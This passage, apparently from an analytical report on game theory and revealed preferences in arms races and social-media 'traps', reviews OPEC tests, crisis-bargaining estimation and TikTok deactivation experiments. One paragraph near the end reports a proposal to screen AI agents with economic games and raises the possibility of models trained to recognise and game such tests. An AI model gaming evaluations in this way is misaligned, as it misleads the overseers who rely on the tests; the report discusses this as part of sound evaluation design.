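The first two terms are the old formula. The last is the rival's responsiveness, m − n, multiplied by R − S, the value to the actor of its rival's restraint. The old formula omitted that value, and a choice is evidence about it only to the extent that the rival responds. For the actor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from competing is 1 − 2(m − n), so it restrains if its own restraint raises the probability of the rival's by more than 0.5. For the actor in Deadlock, the gain is 1 − 0.5(m − n), which is always positive.

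An actor that refuses to restrain, even though its rival has offered to match it, may prefer joint competition, or it may doubt that the rival would keep its word or notice the restraint in time. If the actor fears lone restraint enough, even a small doubt can lead it to refuse. For example, if S in the Prisoner's Dilemma is −5 instead of 1, the actor will restrain only if m is above 7/8. Agreeing to restrain is much more informative than refusing. If the actor ranks lone restraint below joint competition, as it does in all three games, and it restrains when only a match could make that worthwhile, then it must rank R above P, provided that it is pursuing its own ranking and not merely following a code.

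What a competitive choice reveals also depends on the order of moves. An actor that moves last, unlike one that moves first, cannot hope to influence its rival, so if it competes after its rival has irrevocably restrained itself, it shows only that it prefers T to R. Jervis points out that states which can survive being cheated don't need to compete out of fear, and can wait to see what the other side does. Waiting protects them, but their eventual choice may then reveal less about whether they wanted a truce.

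### Races that go on for many rounds

Most races last many rounds, so a rival can respond to what the actor did before. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight an actor gives to the next round relative to the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is low if the actor is impatient or expects the race to end soon. Suppose both sides follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each side restrains itself until somebody competes, then competes in every round after that.

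An actor that breaks the truce gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round. The later losses add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) in present terms. The actor therefore keeps the truce if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, this threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 1/2. In the Deadlock example, it is (2.5 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 2), or 2, which no discount factor can reach, so an actor in Deadlock would break the truce at once, however patient it was. Breaking a truce that was holding is therefore some evidence about R − P, but impatience, or a suspicion that the rival was about to break the truce anyway, would explain the choice equally well.

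Patience makes a truce possible but doesn't guarantee one. If each side expects the other to compete in every round no matter what, a side that restrains itself loses P − S and gains nothing later. Joint competition in every round therefore remains an equilibrium, however high δ is. Two actors may never reach a truce even if both would prefer one and are patient enough to keep it.

Jervis notes that a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated indefinitely can be analysed much like a Stag Hunt. For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and each side chooses at the outset between grim trigger and competing in every round. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the actor's discounted average payoff per round is as follows.

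| Actor's plan | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always competes |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1.9 |
| Always compete | 2.2 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is now the best outcome, and the risk is small because an exploited actor loses only one round before it starts competing too. An actor should choose grim trigger if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, or above 7/15 (about 47 per cent) if S is −5. With the Deadlock payoffs, always competing is still better against either plan.

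A patient actor that competes from the first round therefore reveals more than it would in a single encounter. If it is in this Prisoner's Dilemma, it must have thought the chance of a like-minded rival was below one in nine. An outsider who finds that implausible has some reason to suspect Deadlock, provided the outsider is right about the actor's patience and fear of exploitation. But outsiders often start watching after a race has begun. If the rival is following grim trigger and has already seen the actor compete, it will keep competing whatever the actor does. Each further decision to compete then shows only that the actor prefers P to S.

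## What many observed choices add

An actor that competes almost every time probably gains more from competing than one that competes only slightly more than half the time. With many observed choices, an analyst can estimate how much more and check whether an actor's conduct is consistent. But if the actor takes its rival's conduct as given, observing more choices does not by itself reveal R − P.

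### From frequencies to payoffs

Suppose an actor meets a rival many times, treats each encounter on its own, and always knows the rival's move before choosing. It competes 73 per cent of the time when the rival restrains and 88 per cent of the time when the rival competes. A logit model, commonly used for either-or choices, explains each choice by a difference in payoffs plus random noise, which stands for everything about the occasion that the analyst cannot see. If competing is worth x more than restraint, in units of the noise, the actor competes with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), so x is the natural logarithm of the odds of competing. Those odds are 73 to 27 when the rival restrains, which puts T − R at about 1, and 88 to 12 when the rival competes, which puts P − S at about 2.

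In these estimates, T is above R, so the actor is not in a Stag Hunt. It would also lose more by restraining alone than it would gain by exploiting a rival's restraint. But the following two actors fit the record equally well.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Competes if the rival restrains | Competes if the rival competes | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 88% | 1 |
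| Deadlock | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 73% | 88% | −0.5 |

With 1,000 choices of each kind, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.14 for T − R and 0.19 for P − S. A hundred times as many choices would make both margins ten times smaller, but R − P could still be any number.

An analyst can easily miss this, because estimation software needs a zero point and then produces a value for every payoff. Someone studying whether firms enter a market might set the payoff from staying out at zero whatever the rivals do, which is reasonable if a firm that stays out earns nothing there. The same convention applied to this record makes R and S both zero, T 1 and P 2, so the actor seems to prefer joint competition to joint restraint by two units. Setting the payoff from competing at zero instead makes R − P equal to −1, so the apparent preference shrinks to one unit. Both conventions fit the data perfectly,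 but the first assumes that the actor doesn't care what its rival does when it holds back, and the second assumes the same when it competes. A state that holds back its own missiles is unlikely to be indifferent to its neighbour's. The simplest check is to estimate the model again with a different zero point. If the actor's apparent preference between joint restraint and joint competition changes, it came from the convention.

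### Whether any preferences fit the record

Consistency tests need no model of the noise. They check whether any stable preferences could make all the observed outcomes equilibria. Yves Sprumont's 2000 theorem answers this question for players who move simultaneously, and *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* (Lee, 2011) restates it. The theorem assumes that the observer sees what the players do in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing some of their options. Suitable preferences exist if and only if the choices meet two conditions. The first, persistence under contraction, requires that an outcome the players choose in one game remain a choice in any smaller game that still contains it. It adds a further requirement for games in which only one player has a choice. The second, persistence under expansion, requires that an outcome they choose in each of two games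 also be a choice in the game that combines the options of both.

In a two-sided race, each side might have both options or only one of them, which makes nine games. In four of these, only one side has a choice, and together these four show how each side ranks T against R and P against S. No game offers only joint restraint and joint competition, because if both sides are free to do either, one can also restrain alone. Even a complete record of the nine games therefore does not determine R − P.

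Lee wanted to refute the claim that two rivals are in direct competition, and to detect possible gains from cooperation, without knowing the payoffs. Direct competition here means a zero-sum game, in which whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. Lee proves that such games impose just one further condition, called interchangeability. If two outcomes are both equilibria of a game, combining one player's move from the first with the other player's move from the second must also give an equilibrium.

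A Stag Hunt fails this condition. Joint restraint and joint competition are both equilibria, but one side restraining alone is not, so a complete record would show that the rivals are not in a zero-sum game. The Prisoner's Dilemma passes because joint competition is its only equilibrium, so there is no other equilibrium to combine it with. Its players behave exactly as they would in a zero-sum game with T = 1, R = P = 0, and S = −1, where a truce would gain them nothing. Lee's test can therefore detect the common interest in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

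The zero-sum reading is plausible. Lee points out that a symmetric game becomes zero-sum if each player cares only about the difference between its own return and its opponent's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with returns of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player that competes while its opponent holds back finishes 3 ahead, and the players finish level if both compete or both hold back. Two rivals who care only about their lead would compete, as ordinary players would, but they would be indifferent to a truce.

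### When one side moves first

Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, study players who move in turn and can see all earlier moves. Their observer knows the game tree, prunes branches and records where the players end up in every pruned version. Preferences can explain all these outcomes as subgame perfect equilibria, in which every player chooses well at every point in the tree, if and only if three conditions hold. First, the preferences revealed by trees with only two possible endings must not form a cycle. Second, if the players reach some ending, they must reach it again when the game starts partway along the path to it. Third, when a player passes over a branch, the players must reach the same ending in a tree that contains only that ending and the one to which the branch would have led.

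Ray and Zhou find the same limit as Rubinstein and Salant, that choices cannot reveal an agent's preference between two outcomes it cannot switch between alone. Suppose one side in a race moves first, and the game tree is pruned so that the other side can only match it. The first mover then chooses between joint restraint and joint competition, and so reveals which it prefers. The second mover never faces that choice, however many versions of the tree an observer sees. To learn both sides' preferences, the observer would need to see each side move first.

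The same approach can explain a government that seems to contradict itself. Ray and Zhou give an abstract example that fits a president who decides whether to open arms talks and a legislature that then picks a strong or a weak treaty. The president prefers the strong treaty to no treaty, and no treaty to the weak one, while the legislature prefers the weak treaty to the strong one. The government refuses talks if only the weak treaty is on offer, accepts them if only the strong one is, and chooses the weak treaty if it must accept one of the two. These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking explains them, but the two rankings together do. When both treaties are possible, the president refuses to talk because the legislature would pick the weak one. An observer who treated the government as one person could mistake that refusal for opposition to any treaty.

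These theorems need far more observations than history provides. Ray and Zhou require an observed outcome for every pruned tree. They note that with fewer observations their conditions are still necessary, but it is far from obvious that they are sufficient.

### Testing oil producers

In *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) devised a test of whether producers' behaviour is consistent with the Cournot model, in which each producer chooses the output that maximises its own profit, taking the others' output as given. The test uses ordinary market data, namely the market price and each producer's output in several periods. The data pass if some set of cost functions, unchanged from period to period, could make every observation an equilibrium. Demand may shift between periods in almost any way.

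Almost any record passes the test unless the analyst restricts what the producers' costs could be. Carvajal and colleagues therefore assume that a producer's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, does not fall as its output grows. The test then becomes a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

One of their examples shows how a record can fail the test. Two firms produce 60 and 110 units at a price of 4, and later produce 50 and 100 at a price of 10. In a Cournot equilibrium, the gap between price and marginal cost is proportional to a firm's output. The smaller firm later produces half as much as the larger one, so its gap is half as wide. The larger firm's gap cannot exceed the price of 10, so the smaller firm's gap is at most 5 and its marginal cost is at least 5. Its marginal cost should have been no lower at 60 units, yet it sold those units at a price of 4. The two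 firms cut output together and the price rose, which looks like collusion. The test rules out the innocent explanation that they were playing a Cournot game with stable costs.

Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly output from 1973 to 2009 for twelve members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and seven producers outside it. They used windows of a year or less so that changing costs would be less likely to cause failures. The percentages below are the share of cases that no Cournot model with the costs the test assumes could explain.

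| Countries tested together | Window | OPEC members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 28% | 44% |
| 2 | 6 months | 65% | 83% |
| 3 | 6 months | 89% | 98% |

These failures show that the model is wrong somewhere, but not that the producers were colluding. OPEC exists partly to coordinate its members' output, yet producers outside OPEC failed more often. The test is also pass or fail, and two inconsistent observations are enough to fail it. Carvajal and colleagues say that a test on a large data set should allow for errors.

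Passing the test reveals even less about restraint. In a more general model, each firm expects that if it changes its output by one unit, total output will change by θ units. The Cournot model sets θ at 1, and a higher θ means less competitive behaviour. Without more information about demand, any record that fits a θ of 1 for every firm also fits a θ of 3 for every firm. The test can therefore detect that some firms hold back more than others, but it cannot distinguish firms that all compete from firms that all hold back equally.

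Information about demand can narrow this down. In another of their examples, two firms each sell 5/3 units at a price of 10, and the researcher knows that one more unit would lower the price by at most 3. If θ were 1, price would exceed marginal cost by at most 3 × 5/3, or 5, so marginal cost would be at least 5. One of the firms later sells 2 units at a price of 4, below that minimum, which rules out a θ of 1 but not a θ of 3.

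Firms are easier to study in this way than states. An analyst who knows demand and costs, and assumes that a firm wants only profit, can calculate its profit at outputs the firms have never chosen, including those under joint restraint. This gives a value for R − P, but the value depends on the assumption about what the firm wants, and nobody has a comparable formula for what a missile programme is worth to a government.

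### Estimating payoffs from international crises

Political scientists have tried to estimate states' payoffs from the outcomes of crises. In the logit example the actor knew what its rival had done, but a government in a crisis has to anticipate what the other side will do next. In 1999 Curtis Signorino showed how to include that anticipation in the statistical model. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) recall his simulated example, in which ordinary logit regressions gave results that were far from the process that generated the data, and sometimes completely opposite to it. They describe the 1999 article as a warning rather than a full account of the error.

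Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, estimated payoffs from a crisis game in which neither state fully knows the other's payoffs. A challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does not, the status quo continues. If it does, the target concedes or resists, and if the target resists, the challenger stands firm or backs down. Backing down may carry audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for not carrying out a threat. The analyst observes how often each of the four outcomes occurs and looks for the payoffs that make those frequencies most likely, given variables such as trade, alliances and military strength.

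Lewis and Schultz found that an analyst generally needs several restrictions to determine the payoffs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019) state one of these restrictions in *Estimate the Parameters of a Discrete Crisis-Bargaining Game*, the manual for a software package that fits this model. No variable, not even a constant, may appear in all of one player's payoffs, because adding 5 to every one of the challenger's payoffs, for example, would change none of its choices. Analysts often meet this requirement by setting one payoff per player to zero.

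A challenger gives up the status quo whenever it makes a demand, so with suitable restrictions its choices can show how it ranks the status quo against a fight. The target moves only after a demand, when the status quo has already gone, so nothing it does could contradict the payoff of zero that the model gives it for the status quo. In an arms race already under way, both sides are in a position like the target's, because neither can restore joint restraint alone.

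Payoffs are hard to estimate even when the choices could in principle reveal them. Lewis and Schultz believed that their model always had a single equilibrium, but Jo (2011), in *Nonuniqueness of the Equilibrium in Lewis and Schultz's Model*, found that some payoffs produce several. In Jo's simulations of such cases, the estimates did not always approach the true values as the number of observations grew. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco report in *Estimating signaling games in international relations* (2019) that the usual techniques often missed the true values whatever the sample size, even when the simulated data came from a game with one equilibrium. They propose three new estimators, which, when applied to economic sanctions, indicate that leaders are most likely to threaten sanctions when audience costs are either low or high, a pattern that the usual techniques did not detect.

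Assumptions about what the players know can also drive the results. Lewis and Schultz compared their model with one in which neither side has private information, and attributed the differences to what states learn from each other's signals. Wand (2006), in *Comparing models of strategic choice*, instead attributed them to what the two models assume about the range of possible players. People also may not play the assumed equilibrium. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, ran crisis games in the laboratory and found that behaviour departed from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players update their beliefs correctly and choose the best action given those beliefs. If governments depart from it too, analysts who assume this equilibrium will attribute governments' mistakes to their payoffs.

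### Finding every set of payoffs that fits

Inverse game theory is the computer science term for inferring players' payoffs from their equilibrium play. Inverse reinforcement learning is the related problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior over time, and its multi-agent version allows for agents that respond to one another. Both usually begin with inequalities requiring that no player could have gained by changing its own conduct.

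Kuleshov and Schrijvers, in *Inverse Game Theory* (2015), use correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal and none gains by departing from the move it assigns them. They show that a computer can efficiently find payoffs consistent with the observed play when a few parameters describe the payoffs. If the structure of the game is also unknown, the problem is in general computationally hard.

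Suppose two rivals both compete on 80 per cent of occasions and both restrain on the other 20. An actor that competes when its rival does must not gain by switching, so P is at least as large as S. An actor that restrains when its rival does must not gain by switching either, so R is at least as large as T. Many payoffs satisfy both conditions, including zero for every outcome. But if the analyst also knows that an actor that competes is better off when its rival restrains, then T is above P. R must therefore be above P too, which means the actor prefers joint restraint to joint competition. If the rivals had competed every time, knowing that T is above P would not be enough to infer this preference.

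Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell's *Computational Rationalization* (2011) mainly aims to predict behaviour. Its method picks the least committal prediction whose regret is no higher than that of the observed play under any of the payoff functions being considered, where regret is how much a player could have gained by changing its own move. This can be a good way to forecast a race without settling which payoffs are the true ones, but someone proposing a treaty still needs to know R − P.

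Economists face a similar problem when they do not know the exact rules of a game. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation*, Larsen and Zhang (2026) study trading games, including bargaining between parties with private information. They treat each trader as choosing from a menu of expected outcomes and infer from the choice how much the trader values the good. When they cannot observe actions perfectly, they report bounds on that value rather than a single number. A similar analysis of a race would give a range for R − P. If the range included both positive and negative values, the data would not settle whether the actor wanted a truce.

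### The variation that helps

Changes in cost help an analyst convert payoffs into money. Suppose that competing becomes 1 billion dollars more expensive, whatever the rival does, and that the actor in the logit example then competes against a restraining rival half the time instead of 73 per cent of the time. One unit of noise is then worth about 1 billion dollars, so T − R is about 1 billion and P − S about 2 billion. R − P remains unknown, because the analyst learns from a change in cost only how the actor trades money against competing.

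Changes in what the actor knows help to separate its payoffs from its beliefs. If the actor did not know what its rival would do, and thought it equally likely to restrain or compete, its average gain from competing would be 1.5 and it would compete about 82 per cent of the time. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the actor was certain its rival would compete would estimate P − S at 1.5 instead of 2. If the actor then came to trust its rival more, an analyst making the same mistake would conclude that it was less afraid of restraining alone. Analysts can guard against this mistake by using records of what the actor believed, such as intelligence estimates written before the decision.

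R − P affects the choice only if the order of moves changes. Suppose the actor moves first, knows that its rival will match whatever it does, and chooses with the same amount of noise as before. It would compete about 27 per cent of the time with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and about 62 per cent with the Deadlock payoffs. A few dozen such choices would probably distinguish these two actors, which 100,000 choices of the earlier kind could not do. Outside an experiment, though, an actor can seldom be so sure that its rival will match its move.

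## Asking for choices that depend on what others do

An analyst who can question an actor can ask about situations that never come up in the race, such as what it would do if its rival stopped, or whether it would have both sides stop if it could decide for both. Economists have found ways to make real payments depend on the answers to such questions, which gives people a reason to answer honestly.

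### A choice for every situation

In 1967 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they will do in each situation they might face. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used a version of it with groups of four students in Zurich in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. A token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the student who contributed it. Each student earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44, and one who contributed everything while the others contributed nothing earned 8. In money, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T, R, P and S at 44, 32, 20 and 8, evenly spaced like the 4, 3,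 2 and 1 used earlier.

The students first chose an ordinary contribution. Then they filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. Any entry could therefore cost real money. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody had a reputation to build.

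Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest contributed less than the others did. Thirteen were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

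This was a small sample from one university, but later studies mostly found similar results. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent and unconditional generosity was very rare. It also found that researchers had sometimes used different criteria to sort people into types. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of conditional cooperators as in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types.

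Fischbacher and colleagues used their result to explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose a group has two free riders and two members who each contribute the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If those two start at 12 tokens, each sees an average of 4 and contributes 4 in the second round, then 1.3 in the third and less than half a token in the fourth. An observer who saw only the fourth round would see four people contributing almost nothing, although two of them would match a full contribution from the others.

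The method is simplest when each side has two options. *Conditional cooperation Type stability across games* (2023) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, and everyone states what they would do as the second player after each possible first move. If an actor is always better off when its rival shows restraint, its two answers narrow down its ranking of the outcomes as follows.

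| If the rival restrains | If the rival competes | Type | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Compete | Conditional cooperator | Stag Hunt |
| Compete | Compete | Free rider | Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock |
| Restrain | Restrain | Altruist | R, T, S, P or R, S, T, P |
| Compete | Restrain | Mismatcher | Chicken |

These are the two questions that Binmore used to fill in Adam's payoffs, now with money at stake. An honest conditional cooperator's answers show that R − P is positive, because he ranks R above T and T above P, but a free rider's answers leave the sign of R − P unknown. This hardly matters in the laboratory, because the experimenter set the payoffs and knows that a student who cares only about money would rather have 32 tokens than 20. In an arms race nobody set the payoffs, so an observer can't fill the gap this way.

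Some conditional answers may not express a preference. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* attributes at least 40 per cent of the average conditional response to residual factors such as confusion and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a person has just seen). That estimate assumes that the effects of the different causes add up. A dislike of unequal outcomes accounted for most of the remainder, conformity for some of it, and reciprocity for very little. So probably more people give conditional answers than have Stag Hunt preferences.

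### Three prices for leaving TikTok

To learn a free rider's R − P, somebody has to offer a change in what everyone does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues did this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They suspected that many students used TikTok and Instagram because other students did, but would have preferred that the platforms not exist. In this report's terms, using a platform is competing and deactivating one's account is restraint.

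They recruited students in the summer of 2023 through College Pulse, which runs a student panel. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 336 students who did not use TikTok and 25 who did not use Instagram. Every user put a price on three ways of leaving the platform for four weeks.

The first price was the payment a student would need to leave while everybody else stayed. To encourage honest answers, Bursztyn and colleagues told students that a computer would draw an offer, and that a student selected for the study would receive it only if their answers showed they would accept that much. Exaggerating doesn't help, because it cannot raise the offer. A student who needs $55 but holds out for $90 gets nothing if the computer draws $70. Students chose repeatedly between leaving for a given payment and staying, until their answers placed their price within a $20 range.

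The second price was for leaving after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at the university to leave in exchange for payment.

For the third price, the researchers said they would pick one student at random to decide for all participants at that university. Either everyone's account would stay active, or everyone, including the chosen student, would leave. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for leaving, so the chooser need not worry about harming them. If the chooser went back to the platform early, the shutdown would end for everybody and the chooser would get no payment, so nobody could send the others away and stay on alone.

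Students first chose between R and P with no money involved. Those who wanted everyone to leave then had to say whether they would still want that if keeping the accounts active came with a payment. Those who wanted everyone to stay had to say how much money it would take to change their minds.

| Users of | Payment needed to leave alone (P − S) | Payment needed to leave when the others have been asked to (roughly T − R) | Payment forgone so that everyone leaves (R − P) |
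|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | $24 |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | $6 |

If the payoff from everyone leaving is set at zero, the average TikTok user's payoffs are about $39 for T, 0 for R, −$24 for P and −$79 for S. The Instagram figures are $37, 0, −$6 and −$53. Both sets of payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The value for T is only approximate, because some other students would have refused the payment and stayed. Still, it suggests that assurance would not be enough, because a student who knew that most others were leaving would still want to be paid about $40 to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly warn that a coordination device might not by itself free students from the trap.

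Economists usually measure only the first price, which would value four weeks of TikTok at $55 to its average user.

Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users would have given up money to have everyone leave, compared with only 46 per cent of the Instagram users. The median Instagram user wanted about $10 to accept a joint exit. Instagram users would still have given up $6 for one on average, because a minority had strong feelings. Most Instagram users in the sample were therefore not trapped in this sense.

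### Reasons to doubt the prices

Bursztyn and colleagues could not let students offer money to leave on their own, since anyone can do that for free. The first price therefore could not go far below zero, while the third could, which might have exaggerated the gap between them. To check, they assumed that every user who asked for no payment would pay $210 to leave. The average price for leaving alone was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

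The students' answers might also have reflected a dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which people use for their own convenience. The average user wanted to be paid to give those up, even if everyone else did too. The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without Instagram or TikTok why they still used the platform. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of these users for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok.

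A third of those TikTok users mentioned addiction, which suggests another explanation for the third price. A student might want everyone to leave because it would force the student to stop. But the payment for leaving alone also required staying off the platform, so a student who mainly wanted help with self-control should have accepted a small one. Self-control could explain some of the answers, but it does not easily explain an average of $55.

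The joint exit also never took place. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but on average only 7 per cent of undergraduates at the sampled colleges belonged to the panel. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording may have come close to deception. But respondents took the prospect fairly seriously. Those in the Instagram experiment put its chances at about 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay for it.

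Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, a large share but not a majority.

Those last answers were hypothetical, and the same study shows that such answers can differ widely from the choices people make when money is at stake. The researchers first had users rank three scenarios with no money involved: being the only one to leave, everyone leaving, and nobody leaving. Leaving alone came first for 33 per cent of TikTok users and 29 per cent of Instagram users, although they could have done it at any time. When the researchers offered money, only 8 per cent of TikTok users and 14 per cent of Instagram users were willing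 to leave alone for nothing. Yet hypothetical answers do not always overstate the wish to stop. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said that they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60 per cent would pay for everyone at their university to leave it for four weeks. Living without TikTok for good is a bigger change than a month's break, which may explain part of the difference. An analyst therefore cannot correct hypothetical answers by marking down every stated preference by a fixed amount.

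Fischbacher and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they had their students fill in the contribution table again after the experiment, with no money at stake. The answers were almost identical, but the students had just answered the same questions for money and may only have been repeating their earlier answers.

In January 2025 a ban on TikTok in the United States was due to take effect within days, which would have made its users there leave together. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked 900 young users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app for four weeks. Users answered for two cases, one in which the ban went ahead and one in which they alone were paid to leave TikTok. On average, they thought the ban had a 46 per cent chance of taking effect. The share who valued Instagram more under the ban than when leaving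 alone exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points. The gap was about 16 points for both YouTube and Snapchat. People therefore distinguish between leaving alone and leaving with everyone else when a joint exit is a real possibility, though their answers do not show whether they wanted the ban.

The same researchers also observed some joint restraint in practice. More than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, almost 11 per cent of the total, joined a challenge to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. This shows that some students will act on a wish for joint restraint, at least briefly. The other 89 per cent did not necessarily oppose it, since some may not have used the apps or may have doubted that enough of their friends would join.

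### Voting for the worse game

A vote on the rules is another way to offer people a change in what everyone does. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had groups play a Prisoner's Dilemma and then vote on whether to change its payoffs to make cooperation easier to sustain. A computer sometimes overrode the vote, so the researchers could compare rules the players had chosen with identical rules the computer had imposed. The new payoffs raised cooperation more when the players had chosen them. A rule's value to an actor may therefore depend on how the group adopts it as well as on its penalties.

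Voters can misjudge what a rule would do, so even such a vote is an imperfect test of whether people want joint restraint. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) let subjects choose between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which penalties made cooperation the best choice for everyone. Many voted for the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it left them worse off, because they did not foresee how much the penalties would change the other players' behaviour.

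Adding a rule to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule fines an actor 2 for competing and imposes 0.5 in paperwork costs for restraining. T falls from 4 to 2, R from 3 to 2.5, P from 2 to 0 and S from 1 to 0.5. Every payoff is now lower, but restraint has become the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides should restrain and get 2.5 each, instead of the 2 they get from joint competition without the rule.

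If a voter expects the rival to show restraint under the rule with probability r, the rule is worth 2.5r + 0.5(1 − r), or 0.5 + 2r, to that voter, who should vote for it if r is above 0.75. A voter who notices the fines but expects the rival to change little might put r at 0.4. This voter values the rule at 1.3 and so opposes it, despite preferring joint restraint to joint competition.

In the earlier example, the voter rejected a rule that the rival might have disobeyed. Here the rival would obey, but the voter has failed to work that out. Both voters reject the rule, so an analyst should ask voters for their forecasts as well as their votes. With the Deadlock payoffs used earlier (2.5, 1.5, 2 and 1), the most this rule could give an actor is 1, so it would vote against the rule at any r. A vote in favour therefore rules out that Deadlock actor, while a vote against could come from either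 actor. Votes outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because real rules have exemptions and often burden some competitors more than others.

### Asking governments and companies

In arms talks, a state that would benefit from a truce may claim that it needs large concessions to accept one, because the claim can raise the offer. The TikTok experiment used a random draw to remove this incentive, so a student who asked too much for leaving the platform lost a payment. Negotiators have no equivalent of that draw.

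An actor in a Prisoner's Dilemma wants its rival to show restraint, and the rival is more likely to do so if it expects the actor to do the same. When asked for conditional choices, the actor therefore has a reason to tell a different lie, describing itself as a conditional cooperator and then competing. Fischbacher and colleagues avoided this problem by carrying out the choices participants entered in the table. A company that tells a journalist it would slow down if its competitors did is not bound to do so. Researchers who have surveyed legislators about nuclear arms could not make them act on their answers either.

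Confidential answers reduce the incentive to mislead rivals, but not the pressure to please colleagues. An analyst with access to a company's directors could ask each of them separately whether they would vote to stop if the main competitor had verifiably stopped, and whether they would vote for a rule that stopped both companies. A director who answers yes to the first question ranks R above T. A director who answers yes to the second, and expects both companies to obey the rule, ranks R above P. The analyst would then have to combine the answers using the board's voting rules.

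The laboratory percentages are a poor guide to what those directors would answer. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) accept in their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that college students do not represent all users of social media, and they expect the size of the effect to differ in other groups. Organisations differ from students much more than other users do. A month without Instagram is easy to reverse, while a state that gives up a weapon may be exposed for years, so S could be far lower relative to the other payoffs. The people who run competing companies may also have reached those positions partly because they like to win. However, the evidence that people can demand payment to stop alone and still be willing to pay for everyone to stop does carry over.

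Researchers can put the same questions to AI agents thousands of times. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a 2026 proposal, Chen, Hansen and Lu suggest screening agents before deployment by having them play controlled games with many different payoffs. In an early trial with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, they and a colleague used the strategy method in sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas and other games. The model cooperated often, but its choices hardly changed with the payoffs and had little connection to its stated beliefs about the other player. An analyst who had tried only one set of payoffs could easily have mistaken this for a stable preference for cooperation. Chen and colleagues also think developers might train a model to recognise standard games and cooperate in them. They therefore recommend that evaluators keep varying the payoffs and descriptions, and treat deliberate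 evasion of the test as a violation.

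## Weighing promises and unilateral restraint

Nobody can hold a government or a company to its answers, so an analyst has to work with what the actor volunteers, which is mostly speeches and pledges and occasionally actual restraint. Each of these is evidence only to the extent that a sincere actor would be more likely to offer it than an insincere one. Here, a sincere actor prefers joint restraint to joint competition, while an insincere actor claims that preference but is in Deadlock.

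### Talk that costs nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and commits the sender to nothing. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, every game with such messages has an equilibrium in which they carry no information, and some games have no other kind. This happens, for example, when the sender wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is.

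Rivals in a race are close to that case, because in all three games an actor does better if its rival holds back, and talk of restraint might persuade the rival to do so. Even a Stag Hunt actor that has decided to compete out of fear would like its rival to hold back, because T is greater than P.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead people to efficient outcomes. For instance, two Stag Hunt actors who already know each other's rankings can usefully agree on a date to stop. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes how leaders can reveal their preferences just by saying that they intend to cooperate, if firms under intense competition make expensive adjustments because they expect that cooperation.

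### How far the estimate should move

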